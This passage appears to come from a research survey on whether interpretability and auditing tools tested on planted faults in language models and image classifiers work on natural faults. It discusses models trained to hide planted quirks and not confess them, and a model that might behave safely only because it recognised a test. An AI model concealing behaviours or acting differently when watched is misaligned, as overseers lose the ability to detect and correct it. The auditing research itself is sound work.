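| Students of teachers trained with DPO | 5.6% |

Szablewski and colleagues suggest that the usual training data have an unnatural style, which makes the resulting models easier to interpret. A student is trained only on the teacher's ordinary-sounding answers. Their explanation is plausible but untested. A model that is harder to interpret isn't necessarily more realistic, since few natural faults arise from copying a model with a planted quirk. The 10.8% for the integrated method is better evidence about natural faults, because that method imitates ordinary training.

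Mixing in unrelated data had no consistent effect. Across eight comparisons on OLMo models, the accuracy of activation oracles fell substantially in two, rose substantially in two and hardly changed in four. Minder and colleagues had found that far smaller amounts of unrelated data reliably weakened the traces. The results may differ partly because Szablewski and colleagues kept the behaviour equally strong, whereas mixing had weakened it in the earlier experiments. But the traces also shrank in models whose false beliefs weakened only slightly, so this can't be the whole explanation. A researcher therefore can't assume that mixing makes a test harder.

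The source of the data also mattered. When the researchers planted the submarine behaviour again with synthetic data, the resulting models were generally harder to diagnose than the originals. Changing only the order of the training data made little difference, so the large gaps between methods are unlikely to be chance. However, the researchers tested reordering only on the cake models, where the tools mostly did poorly anyway.

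A detection rate for "models that favour Italian food" therefore means little unless we know how the models acquired the preference. An engineer diagnosing a natural fault usually doesn't know how the model acquired it. She may also lack a version of the model without the fault, and both activation oracles and the logit lens generally did better when they could compare a model with its original version.

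### Tests that are harder than they look

Planting a behaviour can also make a tool look worse than it is. Wang and colleagues argue that researchers should compare every model organism with the model it came from, and propose these criteria:

- The behaviour appears when its trigger is present and is rare when the trigger is absent.
- The model keeps its general knowledge and its ability to hold a conversation.
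- The reasoning it writes is hard to tell apart from the original model's, and its activations don't reveal the subject of its training.

They measure the last of these with Minder and colleagues' method, counting how many of the words it returns relate to the planted behaviour. Researchers have rarely checked all of this. The original reports on AuditBench and the Lottery models, for example, gave only the rate of the behaviour itself.

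When Wang and colleagues re-examined 19 of the Lottery models, the logit lens revealed more about those that had kept more of their general knowledge (a rank correlation of 0.76) and chat quality (0.61). Damage from training may therefore make a behaviour harder to find with this tool, whereas traces make it easier.

In Wang and colleagues' own medical models, the relationship between a model's quality and how much of its bias the Jacobian lens revealed depended on which bias was planted. The lens revealed more of the racial bias in models with higher medical accuracy (a correlation of 0.49), but less of the gender bias in models with better chat quality (−0.40). So an engineer can't correct a test score for damage to the model by always adjusting it in the same direction. These are correlations, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that researchers could meet their criteria for realism without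 making a model more realistic.

Unlike Minder and colleagues, they advise against mixing in chat data, because in all six of their comparisons it made the model's reasoning easier to distinguish from the original's. With one data source, for example, 11.1% of the reasoning contained bulleted lists, compared with 1.5% for the original model. There was also almost nothing for mixing to fix. The activations of the unmixed medical models barely revealed the subject of their training, so narrow training evidently doesn't always leave a readable trace.

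Wang and colleagues prefer DPO, followed by averaging the trained weights with the original ones:

W = (1 − q) W_original + q W_trained

In one model biased by age, reducing q from 1 to 0.8 left the rate of biased answers about the same. Moving towards the original weights also restored medical accuracy and made the reasoning more natural. The bias fades if q is reduced too far, and in this model it became too weak at 0.6.

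Another problem is that a planted behaviour may barely appear. Kane and colleagues checked 13 AuditBench models against preregistered criteria, fixed before they looked at the results, and only seven clearly showed their planted behaviour. The seven include the models that oppose AI regulation, invent citations and defend the dignity of inanimate objects. The six that failed include the models meant to flatter users, promote themselves and favour Russia's interests. Some of these behaviours are subtle by design, so the check may have missed them.

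Failures like these can greatly distort a tool's score. Suppose a tool identifies 5 of the 13 behaviours, all in models that passed. Its detection rate is 38% over the whole set but 71% over the seven models that clearly have something to detect. All 13 models learned their behaviours from demonstrations and were then trained with KTO not to confess to them, the combination on which AuditBench's tools did worst. Weak behaviour may explain some of that poor performance, though the main AuditBench results come from Llama models that Kane and colleagues didn't check.

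### Behaviours that nobody planted

Researchers don't know the correct diagnosis of a natural behaviour in advance, as they do for one they planted. *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) uses the results of experiments on the prompt instead. If an explanation is right that a feature of the prompt causes a behaviour, changing that feature should change how often the behaviour occurs.

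Their system, CHIVE, applies this to prompts taken mostly from real conversations with chatbots. It samples 30 answers to each prompt, and an AI agent flags unexpected behaviour. The agent then edits the prompt in different ways, typically 10 to 15 for the evaluation data, samples 30 new answers each time and measures the change. Another AI judge checks how well these experiments support the agent's explanation. The researchers use only the measured changes to score tools, and don't treat the explanation as the truth.

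In one case, Gemma-3-27B had to explain a program containing a function called randomNum(max, min). The function multiplies a random fraction by "max", rounds down and adds "min", so with the inputs 10 and 2 it returns a number from 2 to 11. Gemma described the range as 2 to 9. It made this kind of mistake in 26 of 30 answers. When the agent renamed the parameters "a" and "b" and changed nothing else, the mistake appeared in only 1 of 30. The names "upper" and "lower" also triggered it, but "multiplier" and "offset" did not. Gemma evidently relied on the names instead of working through the arithmetic.

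Karvonen and colleagues turned such experiments into claims that a particular edit would change the rate of a behaviour by at least 30 percentage points. They counted a claim as true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15, and left out those in between. The false claims are plausible because each describes an edit that the investigating agent had thought worth trying. After removing vague, irreproducible and confounded cases, they had 1,294 claims about Gemma.

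A second agent read each conversation and estimated the probability that the claim was true. It could also consult one of three tools that read activations: an activation oracle, a sparse autoencoder or a natural-language autoencoder, which describes an activation in free text. All three had helped in at least some earlier tests on planted behaviours, and Karvonen had led the development of activation oracles. The table gives the chance that the agent gave a higher probability to a random true claim than to a random false one.

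| Information | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| With activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| With natural-language autoencoder | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| With sparse autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

No tool helped any of the agents, and two of the tools made Gemini considerably worse. The result was the same for a second target model, and neither more tool calls nor an overnight search for better prompts changed it.

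The agents did take the tools' output into account. The natural-language autoencoder changed Claude's verdict on 16% of the true claims and 10% of the false ones, mostly towards "no effect". As a result, Claude's detection rate for edits that mattered fell from 73% to 63%, and its false alarm rate fell from 26% to 19%. The tool made Claude more likely to answer "no effect" but no better at telling true claims from false ones.

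Karvonen and colleagues attribute this to the outputs, which almost always describe both the feature of the prompt and the behaviour but hardly ever connect them. For the natural-language autoencoder, a judge found an explicit statement that one caused the other for only 3 of 479 true claims (0.6%). Reading every position in the conversation, rather than only those the agent had chosen, raised this to 1.2%. Vaguer hints appeared for 47% of true claims but also for 30% of false ones, and adding them to the agent's estimate improved its score by just 0.001.

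Such hints can mislead the agent. When a user asked what goals streamers set on the video site Twitch, Gemma looked up a channel called "xqc", which the user had never mentioned. It had copied the name from a default setting of an unrelated function. The tool described the model as listing famous streamers, and xqc is one. The agent therefore wrongly concluded that changing the default would make no difference. Without the tool, the agent had leaned towards the right answer.

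With a planted secret, an agent can look for a concept that doesn't belong in the conversation. If a model is hiding the word "gold", its activations may represent gold in a conversation that never mentions it. In CHIVE, the causes are in the prompt, where the agent can read them. The agent has to decide which of the prompt's many features matters, and a list of what the model represents isn't enough to determine that.

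This is a convincing account of why the tools failed here, but it doesn't isolate the effect of planting. Agents in auditing games must discover an unknown behaviour, while CHIVE names the behaviour and a possible cause and asks for a verdict. Pando used planted rules but a task more like CHIVE's, predicting a model's answers to new inputs. Sparse autoencoders gave no reliable help there either, so the task may matter as much as the origin of the behaviour. The tools that helped in Pando were based on gradients, and CHIVE didn't include any.

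Karvonen and colleagues respond that discovering a cause may be the easier part. They took four published cases in which a natural-language autoencoder had suggested the cause of a strange behaviour, and gave two older Claude models only a description of the behaviour. In every case, each model named the cause within its first three guesses in at least 60% of attempts. Someone had already noticed these behaviours, however, and the researchers accept that a tool may still help an auditor notice one, for instance by scanning many conversations for unusual outputs.

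The researchers mention other limits in their summary. Anyone who can sample from the model could try the edit, so the test is only a proxy for cases where no such check exists. Most of the behaviours are simple, such as coding mistakes, while audits of new models often concern what a model believed when it did something suspicious. They did not allow steering, because changing the activations would come close to running the experiment. They conclude that causal claims based on these tools are only "suggestive evidence" for now.

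In a comment on *Evaluating Explanations of LLM Behavior In The Wild with Counterfactual Experiments*, a forum version of that summary, co-author Samuel Marks calls the test fair and takes the result as evidence against the tools. He expects them to be most useful where experiments on the prompt are impractical. For example, a model might refrain from serious harm only because it has silently recognised a safety test, and it is very hard to build a test realistic enough to rule that out. His hope is reasonable but inherently difficult to check.

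One method has shown some success on both planted and natural behaviours. Kane and colleagues' test, which fine-tunes a small share of the weights on examples of a suspected behaviour, separated their seven AuditBench models from the original Qwen. They then tried it on Qwen3.6-35B, which sometimes falsely reports having run code. When they trained only 5% of the adjustable weights, the model's score for this behaviour was 64% of its score when they trained all of them. The figure was 0% for angry outbursts and for recommending hard drugs, neither of which an extensive search had found in this model. The test also distinguished Gemma-3-27B, which tends to express distress in long conversations, from two models that don't.

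Other researchers had already documented these two natural behaviours, so they don't give a detection rate. The best share of weights also varied. It was 10% to 20% for the AuditBench models and 15% to 25% when comparing Gemma with other models, but 5% was enough to separate Gemma's distress from unrelated behaviours. A share chosen using planted faults might therefore be wrong for a natural one.

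### How software testers approached the problem

Software engineers have used planted faults since the 1970s. In mutation testing, they make small changes to a program, such as replacing a plus sign with a minus sign, and check whether the program's tests fail. *What Are We Really Testing in Mutation Testing for Machine Learning?* (2021) describes the two assumptions behind this method. One is that competent programmers write nearly correct programs, so real faults are small. The other, the coupling effect, is that tests that catch simple faults also catch complicated ones.

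Engineers then compared the changed programs, or mutants, with real faults. *Assessing Test Case Prioritization on Real Faults and Mutants* (2018) reviews the main studies. In the first, Daran and Thévenod-Fosse found that mutants and real faults produced similar errors and failures. Andrews and colleagues found that carefully chosen mutants give a good indication of whether a set of tests will detect real faults. Later work examined whether this holds when the tests cover the same amount of code. But Patterson and colleagues, who studied methods for deciding which tests to run first, concluded that mutants may be a poor substitute for real faults. The suitability of mutants may therefore depend on what researchers use them for.

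Whether results carry over also depends on the kind of fault. *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (2026) treats mutants as valid substitutes for real faults in many settings, but notes that standard mutants may over-represent simple arithmetic and logical bugs and under-represent faulty algorithms. According to *An Empirical Study of the Realism of Mutants in Deep Learning* (2025), no earlier work had systematically examined how well mutants represent real faults in deep learning. One obstacle is that real faults are hard to collect, and Morovati and colleagues could reproduce only 52% of those in curated datasets.

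A mutant doesn't have to look like a real fault to be useful, as long as the tests that catch it also catch real ones. Interpretability researchers could apply the same standard by scoring several tools on the same task, with both planted and natural faults, and checking whether the tools that do better on one kind also do better on the other. CHIVE could supply the natural faults. Until such a study is done, interpretability researchers have less reason than software engineers to expect results on planted faults to carry over. A competent programmer's mistakes are likely to be small, as mutants are, but nobody writes a network's weights by hand, so that argument doesn't apply to networks.

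### Which inferences are sound

Limits that follow from a tool's construction carry over completely. If a heat map ignores a network's upper layers, it will miss a fault there whether a researcher planted it or it arose by accident. An explanation of why a tool fails can also carry over if it applies to both planted and natural faults. Zhong and colleagues concluded from Pando that some tools show what a model represents rather than what it uses, and CHIVE's results on natural behaviours fit that explanation.

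A poor result on planted faults is good evidence against a tool if the test was easy, meaning that the model clearly showed the behaviour and still worked normally, and the tool had every advantage, including the original model for comparison. An engineer can reasonably expect the same version of the tool to do no better on similar natural faults. She can't conclude this from a test on one of the six AuditBench models that failed the preregistered check.

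A good result on planted failures shows that a tool can find faults of that kind, but its detection rate doesn't carry over to natural ones. For activation oracles, rates measured with the usual training methods are probably higher than they would be for behaviours that a model acquires in ordinary training, since the rate fell from 41.1% to 10.8% with the integrated method. A tool could still do better on natural failures than on planted ones, because damage to the model can hide a planted behaviour from some tools. A ranking of tools can be trusted only if it holds across several training methods and base models, and few patterns in the Lottery experiments did.

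Results from planted tags in X-rays should carry over much better than results from a language model with an added quirk. An image classifier learns a planted tag the same way it learns a natural one, through ordinary training on images in which the tag predicts the diagnosis. The engineer can also match the planted tag's size, contrast and frequency to those of the tags hospitals use. The results would still be too optimistic if the planted tag predicted the diagnosis perfectly and the real one did so only most of the time, because the model would then rely less on the real tag.

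## How would one forecast a tool's success before using it?

An engineer who has no reliable detection rate for her kind of fault can still test whether a tool's output contains the answer she needs. In *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation*, Chen, Johnson and colleagues (2022) propose a simulated evaluation, or SimEval, which trains a simple machine-learning model (the "agent") on exactly what a user would see. If the agent can't learn to answer the user's question from that information, a person probably can't either.

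### A trained stand-in for the user

To run a SimEval, researchers first generate examples, each pairing what the user would see with the correct answer to her question. If the question is about a whole model, such as whether its training data contained an error, they have to train many models, some with the fault and some without. Then they train the agent on some of the examples and test it on the rest. They repeat this for each tool, and once without any explanation as a baseline.

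In one task, the models predict from census data whether an adult earns more than $50,000. Chen and colleagues planted a bug by changing the age of some high earners to 38, the average age, because careless analysts sometimes fill in missing values with the average. Each example contained up to 1,000 people's records, with the model's prediction and an explanation for each person. The explanations came from SHAP, LIME or a generalised additive model (GAM), which adds up a separate curve for each feature and so needs no other explanation method.

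Eighty people recruited online then did the same task, 20 for each kind of explanation. They saw the 1,000 records as scatter plots and practised on 15 models with feedback before judging 15 more. The table gives the share of correct answers. Guessing would score about 50%.

| Information | Agent, 10 records | Agent, 1,000 records | People, 1,000 records |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 84% | 100% | 67% |
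| GAM | 88% | 100% | 64% |
| LIME | 57% | 76% | 48% |
| Predictions only | 57% | 67% | 41% |

SimEval correctly identified the two explanations that helped people, but it poorly predicted how much they would help. With SHAP, SimEval's agent was always right, while people were right only two-thirds of the time. Chen and colleagues therefore advise researchers to rely on large differences between explanations and ignore the exact scores.

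The best explanation also depended on the question. When the user had to say whether raising a feature would raise the prediction, the agent scored 99.7% with LIME and 65% with SHAP. People scored 69% with LIME and 41% with SHAP. This fits Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem that methods such as SHAP can't guarantee an answer to that question.

The strength of the bug mattered too. With SHAP, the agent was always right at 20% and 30%, but averaged 82% accuracy at 10%, with large differences between runs. Anyone forecasting success on "missing values" therefore has to specify how many values are missing.

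In a test on dog-breed classifiers trained with random labels, an agent that saw the images and predictions detected the bug more than 95% of the time. An agent that saw heat maps instead of predictions scored 50% to 65%. Adebayo and colleagues likewise found that people rejected such a classifier because of its predictions.

A SimEval requires labelled examples of the fault, and the human participants also practised on such examples. The method can therefore forecast whether users will recognise a fault they have learned to look for, but not whether they will discover one they have never considered.

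Other researchers have varied the method. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) measures how much training with explanations improves an agent's predictions of a model's output. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) uses language models as the simulated users and compares them with people.

### The fraud analysts

*A Case Study on Designing Evaluations of ML Explanations* (Martin, Chen and colleagues, 2023) compared SimEvals with an existing study of professional fraud analysts. The analysts decided whether online purchases were fraudulent. For each purchase, they saw 112 details and a model's score, and some also saw an explanation that listed the six most important details. The three explanation methods were LIME, TreeSHAP and TreeInterpreter. The researchers measured the share of possible revenue lost to wrong decisions.

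None of the explanations significantly reduced the losses, for either the agents or the analysts. Martin and colleagues take this agreement as initial evidence in favour of SimEvals, but it is weak evidence, because two studies that are too small to detect a difference will usually both find none, even if the first doesn't predict the second. Each agent had only 1,000 purchases for training and 500 for testing. With TreeInterpreter, the agent lost 7.1% of revenue, compared with 9.7% with the score alone. That would be a useful saving, but the 90% confidence interval for the 9.7% figure runs from 4.7% to 12.7%. The analysts' losses were slightly higher with TreeInterpreter (10.0%) than with the score alone (9.2%).

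The analysts' results were also already known, so this was not a forecast. And the question was whether a purchase was fraudulent, not whether the model was faulty.

### Information that people don't use

Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, explain why an agent can succeed where a person fails. They define the value of information as

Δ = E_v[max_a E(u | a, v)] − max_a E(u | a)

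where v is what the user sees, a is her decision and u is how well it turns out. The first term is the average result for an ideal user, who knows exactly how likely a fault is for every possible output. The second is the best result she could get by always making the same decision. If Δ is zero, nothing she sees can help her do better than that. Predictive information is therefore necessary, but a real user may overlook or misread it.

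In one experiment, Guo and colleagues trained two language models, one with toxic comments in its training data and one without. A third model, Qwen3-14B, served as the auditor and judged from a sparse autoencoder's features whether a model had learned from toxic comments. The top three features contained nearly all the useful information, yet they raised the auditor's accuracy by only 2 percentage points. Using five features raised it by 4 points, although the extra two added almost no information.

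The information a user needs doesn't have to come from the tool. In an earlier study that Guo and colleagues re-analysed, people tried to spot fake hotel reviews. LIME heat maps improved their accuracy by 10 points, and heat maps that highlighted random words improved it by 7. Random highlighting contains no information about a review, so it must have changed how people used the text or the model's prediction. Guo and colleagues therefore object to judging an explanation only by the information it contains.

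Instructions can also affect how people interpret a tool's output. In a pilot study, Chen and colleagues told people that a positive importance score contributes to a high price for a piece of furniture. Many concluded from a positive score for length that a longer item would cost more, which is often false. The researchers shortened the definition for the main study.

### Which failures are harder to find

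In *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models*, Plumb, Johnson and colleagues (2022) varied the failure instead of the explanation. They tested four programs that search for blind spots, which are groups of similar images on which a classifier does much worse than usual. For instance, some skin-cancer classifiers rely on the ink dermatologists use to mark lesions, so they perform differently on marked and unmarked skin.

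The researchers trained 100 classifiers to detect a square among other simple shapes. They created blind spots by mislabelling every training image of a certain kind, such as those with both a square and a circle. They independently varied the number of blind spots (one to three) and the number of features that defined each (five to seven). A program counted as finding a blind spot if it returned groups in which at least 80% of the images came from that blind spot, and these groups together covered at least 80% of it.

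All four programs found a smaller share of the blind spots when a classifier had more of them. Three of the four did worse on blind spots defined by more features, which are also rarer. All four did worse when a blind spot depended on whether the square was in the upper or lower half of the image.

The first two patterns also appeared in classifiers trained on real photographs, where "elephants with people" was a narrower blind spot than "zebras". But the programs found far fewer of the blind spots, even though the researchers lowered both thresholds to 50%.

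| Program | Found in images of shapes | Found in photographs |
|---|---|---|
| PlaneSpot (the researchers' own) | 88% | 48% |
| Spotlight | 79% | 14% |
| Domino | 64% | 38% |
| Barlow | 43% | 9% |

An engineer could reasonably use these results to predict that a rare, narrowly defined fault will be harder to find than a common one. She couldn't use them to predict detection rates, or even how the tools will rank, since Domino overtook Spotlight on photographs. Plumb and colleagues caution that natural blind spots may differ from those caused by mislabelling.

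These programs depend on the classifier making errors on the images they examine, so they would miss its reliance on a hospital tag if the test images carried the same tags as the training images.

### Forecasts that researchers have scored

A search of arXiv found no advance forecast that scored how well a white-box tool would diagnose failures. The nearest example is the black-box audit in Liu and Yang's *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (2026). They trained eight models to predict how stroke patients would fare, and made 24 faulty copies with one planted flaw each, such as a risk factor with its effect reversed. The auditor, the language model GPT-6 Astra, had access only to a model's predictions for inputs it chose, but its instructions named the three kinds of flaw. It audited each model three times.

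Liu and Yang compare the results with what they had expected:

| Forecast | Result |
|---|---|
| At least 70% of audits will find the planted flaw | 96% did |
| At most 10% of the reported problems will fail a check on the model | 60% failed |
| The auditor will beat a purpose-written script at finding reversed risk factors | It found 7 of 8, and the script found all 8 |
| Tree-based models will be the hardest to describe | Neural networks were |
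| About 10% of the unexpected relationships it reports will hold in later patients | 11% held |

The forecasts were much too optimistic about false alarms. The auditor reported at least one problem in 21 of its 24 audits of sound models. Treating any report as a sign of a faulty model would have given a detection rate of at least 96% but a false alarm rate of 88%. However, 63% of the reports that failed the check described real effects too small to pass it. A forecast therefore has to define in advance what counts as a correct report, including how large a problem must be.

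The auditor missed only one flaw, the smallest of the reversed risk factors. The three audits of each faulty model always agreed, so 72 audits provided no more evidence than 24 would have. A test of a forecast should therefore use the number of models as its sample size.

*Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026), a paper on automated scores for neuron descriptions, is a good example of how to write a forecast. Before extending a pilot study from 40 neurons to 400, its researchers wrote down three possible outcomes and the statistical test that would decide between them. They also committed not to exclude data or change the scoring afterwards.

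### Six questions to ask in order

The procedure below synthesizes the evidence. It is not an established standard, and nobody has tested it as a whole. It starts with questions an engineer can often answer without an experiment.

1. Can the output differ between a faulty model and a healthy one? If a proof or a suitable sanity check shows that it can't, she can reject the tool.
2. Will the trigger be in the data she examines? If a share p of inputs contains the trigger, a random sample of n inputs includes it at least once with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For most tools, this is an upper limit on the detection rate. If 1% of inputs contain the trigger, she needs about 300 inputs to have a 95% chance of including one.
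3. Must she already suspect the fault? If so, the forecast should cover only confirming it. A good SimEval result doesn't remove this restriction.
4. Does a cheap baseline do as well? If it does, she should forecast no uplift, however high the tool's detection rate is.
5. Did researchers test the tool on failures that arose in a similar way? If they didn't, she should forecast a wide range. The fall from 88% to 48% for PlaneSpot shows how far a rate can drop even when researchers plant both sets of faults in the same way.
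6. Can she act on the output? She has to turn it into a hypothesis and then check it. *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (2023) found that people who saw the same group of images formed different hypotheses about a model's weakness. Even a description that fitted most of the group didn't guarantee that the model did badly on all such images.

### An X-ray classifier that relies on a hospital tag

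Suppose the engineer is considering plain gradient heat maps for her knee classifier. These maps can differ between faulty and sound models, and a SimEval could show whether they do for classifiers like hers. If she collects X-rays from several hospitals, her data will probably contain the tag, and a map may draw her attention to it even though she doesn't suspect it.

The main difficulty is that heat maps often mark a tag even when the classifier ignores it. The user can check by covering the tag and seeing whether the classifier's answer changes. This check needs no heat map once she has thought of the tag, so it belongs in the baseline, along with the classifier's accuracy at each hospital. Results from planted tags should carry over to her case. If the classifier does rely on the tags, she can remove them and retrain it.

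These answers suggest a moderate uplift. The numbers in the forecast are judgements, not measurements:

> Two groups of 100 engineers will each examine 50 classifiers that rely on a hospital tag and 50 that ignore it, one classifier per engineer. Nobody will warn the engineers about tags. Each engineer will have two hours, 50 X-rays from several hospitals, the classifier's predictions, its accuracy at each hospital and a program for covering parts of an image. One group will also have gradient heat maps. The group without heat maps will report reliance on the tag for 20 of the classifiers that rely on it and 5 of those that ignore it. The group with heat maps will report it for 30 and 8.

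Each engineer examines only one classifier because finding a tag would make her suspect the next classifier. The forecast is wrong if the group with heat maps identifies no more faulty classifiers than the other group. If the true detection rates were 60% and 40%, this would happen less than 3% of the time. The forecast is also wrong if the group with heat maps raises 14 or more false alarms.

### A language model that favours one group of users

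Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a chatbot gives more generous feedback to users from one group, such as nurses, but doesn't know which group to check. She is considering a sparse autoencoder. A feature for "nurse" would be active whenever a user mentions being a nurse, whether or not the model favours nurses.

Lee and colleagues describe a similar ambiguity in a hypothetical translation model whose training data contains only male doctors. A neuron that leads the model to choose a masculine word might represent "doctor", which would suggest bias, or "male". Only texts about female doctors, or about men who are not doctors, can show which one it represents.

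General test questions are also likely to lack the trigger, since the user has to mention the group. But the investigator can get a list of active features without suspecting a particular group.

Her cheap baseline is strong. She can submit the same piece of work many times, changing only the group the user mentions, and compare the feedback. Karvonen and colleagues spent about $1 to $2 on each of their investigations with edited prompts, although checking a long list of groups would cost more. To get ideas for groups to test, she can have the model write users' messages, a method that revealed the trigger in a similar AuditBench model.

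Most successes with sparse autoencoders come from planted behaviours, while favouritism could easily arise in ordinary training. Even when the tool's output is relevant, an AI agent may fail to form the right hypothesis from it. The auditor should therefore expect little uplift:

> An AI agent will audit 100 models that learned to favour one group during ordinary training and 100 that favour none. For each model, the agent will compare feedback on identical work for 200 groups, including any that appear when the model writes users' messages. The agent may name one group or none. It will name the right group for 70 of the affected models and wrongly name a group for 10 of the unaffected models. Adding a sparse autoencoder will help it identify at most five more affected models and will not reduce the number of false alarms.

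The baseline forecast is wrong if the agent identifies the group in fewer than 60 of the affected models. The forecast for the sparse autoencoder is wrong if the 95% confidence interval for the autoencoder's gain lies entirely above five models, or if the autoencoder clearly reduces false alarms without lowering the detection rate.

Nobody has 100 natural examples of such favouritism, so researchers would have to alter part of the data in an ordinary training stage, as Szablewski and colleagues did for their "integrated" models. An auditor with a single chatbot can't test the forecast herself, but it gives her a reason to spend her budget on matched prompts before a sparse autoencoder.

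## What does a clean result from a partial tool prove?

Suppose an engineer runs a tool on her knee X-ray classifier and the tool flags nothing. The conclusions she can draw depend on how often the tool misses each kind of fault and how likely each fault was before she ran it. In this invented example, the classifier has at most one fault. It may rely on a hospital's tag (class A), rely on a fainter mark left by the scanner (class B), or have learned from wrong labels (class C). The tool detects 90% of class A faults, 50% of class B and none of class C, and it flags 10% of sound classifiers.

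| | Probability before | Chance of a clean result | Product | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class A | 4% | 10% | 0.4% | 0.5% |
| Class B | 4% | 50% | 2.0% | 2.3% |
| Class C | 2% | 100% | 2.0% | 2.3% |
| No fault | 90% | 90% | 81.0% | 94.8% |

By Bayes' theorem, each probability after the result is the product in that row divided by the sum of the products, 85.4%. The clean result lowers the total probability of a fault from 10% to about 5.2%. But class C becomes slightly more likely, because a classifier with that fault always gets a clean result and a sound one gets it only 90% of the time. (If the tool also raised false alarms on 10% of class C classifiers, C would rise only to 2.1%.)

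Even a tool that detected every fault in A and B would leave a 2.4% chance of a fault, all of it in class C. To get below that, the engineer needs a tool that covers C.

False alarms weaken a clean result too. For each class, the odds of that fault against no fault change by the factor

miss rate / (1 − false alarm rate)

For class A the factor is 0.1/0.9, or one ninth. If the tool flagged half of all sound classifiers, the factor would rise to one fifth, and the total probability of a fault after a clean result would be 8.9%.

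### How well is a detection rate known?

The detection rates in such a table come from tests on planted faults, and researchers rarely have many of these. Suppose a tool finds all of 14 independent planted faults. A tool with a true miss rate of m would do this with probability (1 − m)¹⁴, which is 5% when m is about 19%. So at 95% confidence, the tool's true miss rate could still be as high as about 19%. Lowering that limit to 5% would require testing 59 faults without a miss.

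The usual formula for error bars shows no uncertainty after a perfect record. For a measured rate p in n tests, it gives p ± 1.96√(p(1 − p)/n), which is 100% ± 0 when every test succeeds. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) warn against the formula in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals With Fewer Than a Few Hundred Datapoints*. In their simulations with 100 test questions, intervals that should have contained the true value 95% of the time did so only 92.5% of the time. They recommend the Wilson interval, which corrects for small samples, or a Bayesian calculation.

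If every miss rate is equally likely beforehand, the Bayesian calculation gives an average miss rate of 1/16, or about 6%, after 14 successes in 14 tests. Suppose the tool seemed perfect because it scored 14 out of 14 on both A and B. With a 6% miss rate for each class, a clean result leaves a 3.0% chance of a fault instead of 2.4%. If both miss rates were 19%, it would leave a 4.2% chance.

AuditBench's 56 models are not 56 independent tests, because they share 14 behaviours, each trained into four models. If a tool found the behaviour in all 56, treating them as independent would put the upper limit on its miss rate at about 5% instead of 19%. The 5% limit would be too low, because success depends heavily on the behaviour. Using ordinary chat, Sheshadri and colleagues' agent nearly always found the concern for animal welfare but usually missed the deference to users. Testing another model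 with the same behaviour therefore adds little evidence about behaviours the tool has not been tested on.

The US Department of Defense's *Nondestructive Evaluation System Reliability Assessment* (2009), a handbook on inspecting parts for cracks, illustrates the point with a barrel of red and green apples. If five inspectors look at the same apple and agree that it is red, they know no more about the proportion of red apples in the barrel than one inspector would. Likewise, AuditBench's 16 runs per model measure how consistently the agent finds one behaviour, but give little evidence about whether it would find another.

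The four versions of a behaviour are not identical apples, since the training method also affects success. Averaged across tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest group of models and 22.2% on the hardest. The 56 models are therefore worth somewhere between 14 and 56 independent tests. A standard approximation is

effective number = 56 / (1 + 3ρ)

where ρ is the correlation between results on two versions of the same behaviour. A correlation of 0.5 gives about 22 tests, and a perfect record would then be compatible with a miss rate of up to about 13%. The adjustment can be large in practice. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, found that allowing for related questions could more than triple the standard error of a language model's test score, which is like having less than a ninth as many questions.

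Researchers picked the 14 behaviours rather than drawing them at random from all those a model might hide, and none of these limits covers that choice.

### Error seeding

Software engineers have also used planted faults to estimate how many natural ones a program contains. Mills developed this method, called error seeding, in 1972. Engineers plant S bugs, and testers who don't know which bugs are planted find v of them along with n natural ones. The estimated number of natural bugs is

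N = S × n / v

If engineers plant 20 bugs and the testers find 15 of them, the testers presumably also found about three quarters of the natural bugs. If they found 6 natural bugs, the estimated total is 20 × 6 / 15 = 8, so about 2 remain. With only 20 planted bugs, the true detection rate could plausibly be anything from 53% to 89%, which puts the total number of natural bugs between about 7 and 11.

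*Software Testing Models Against Information Security Requirements* (2013) gives a related formula for testers who continue until they have found every planted bug. If they have found no more than k natural bugs by then, their confidence that the program contains at most k is S/(S + k + 1), where S is the number of planted bugs. With 19 planted bugs and no natural ones found, their confidence that there are no natural bugs is 19/20, or 95%. A single natural bug would be equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the order of discovery, so it would come last, and be missed, only one time in 20. The formula ignores how likely bugs were to begin with, so the 95% is not the probability that the program has no bugs.

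Both formulas assume that planted and natural bugs are equally easy to find. *The Detection of Human Spreadsheet Errors by Humans versus Inspection (Auditing) Software* (2010) notes that people tend to plant simple faults, and reports that error seeding has worked for easy errors but failed to predict how many difficult ones remain. If the natural bugs in the example were half as likely to be found as the planted ones, there would be 16 of them, and 10 would remain instead of 2. Planted and natural faults in machine-learning models can differ in the same way.

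Error seeding has another weakness when the result is clean. If n is zero, the estimate is zero whether the tool found 19 of the 20 planted faults or only one, so the engineer still needs the Bayesian calculation.

Engineers can also estimate the total number of bugs without planting any, by comparing two groups of testers. In an example from Microsoft's *Estimating Hidden Bug Count*, each group finds 20 bugs, with 4 in common. The second group therefore found 20% of the first group's bugs. If its 20 bugs are also 20% of all bugs, there are 100 in total. But if some bugs are easy for everyone to find, the two lists will overlap too much and the estimate will be too low.

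Counting bugs also gives every bug equal weight. *An Upper Bound on the Probability* (2026) argues that a decision to release software should depend on the chance that a user will encounter an undiscovered defect, rather than on an estimate of the number of defects.

### Can miss rates be multiplied?

Suppose the engineer runs another tool with the same rates and gets a second clean result. If the two tools miss faults independently, their miss rates multiply to 1% for class A and 25% for class B. If their false alarms are also independent, the probability of a fault falls to 4.0%, while the probability of a class C fault rises to 2.6%.

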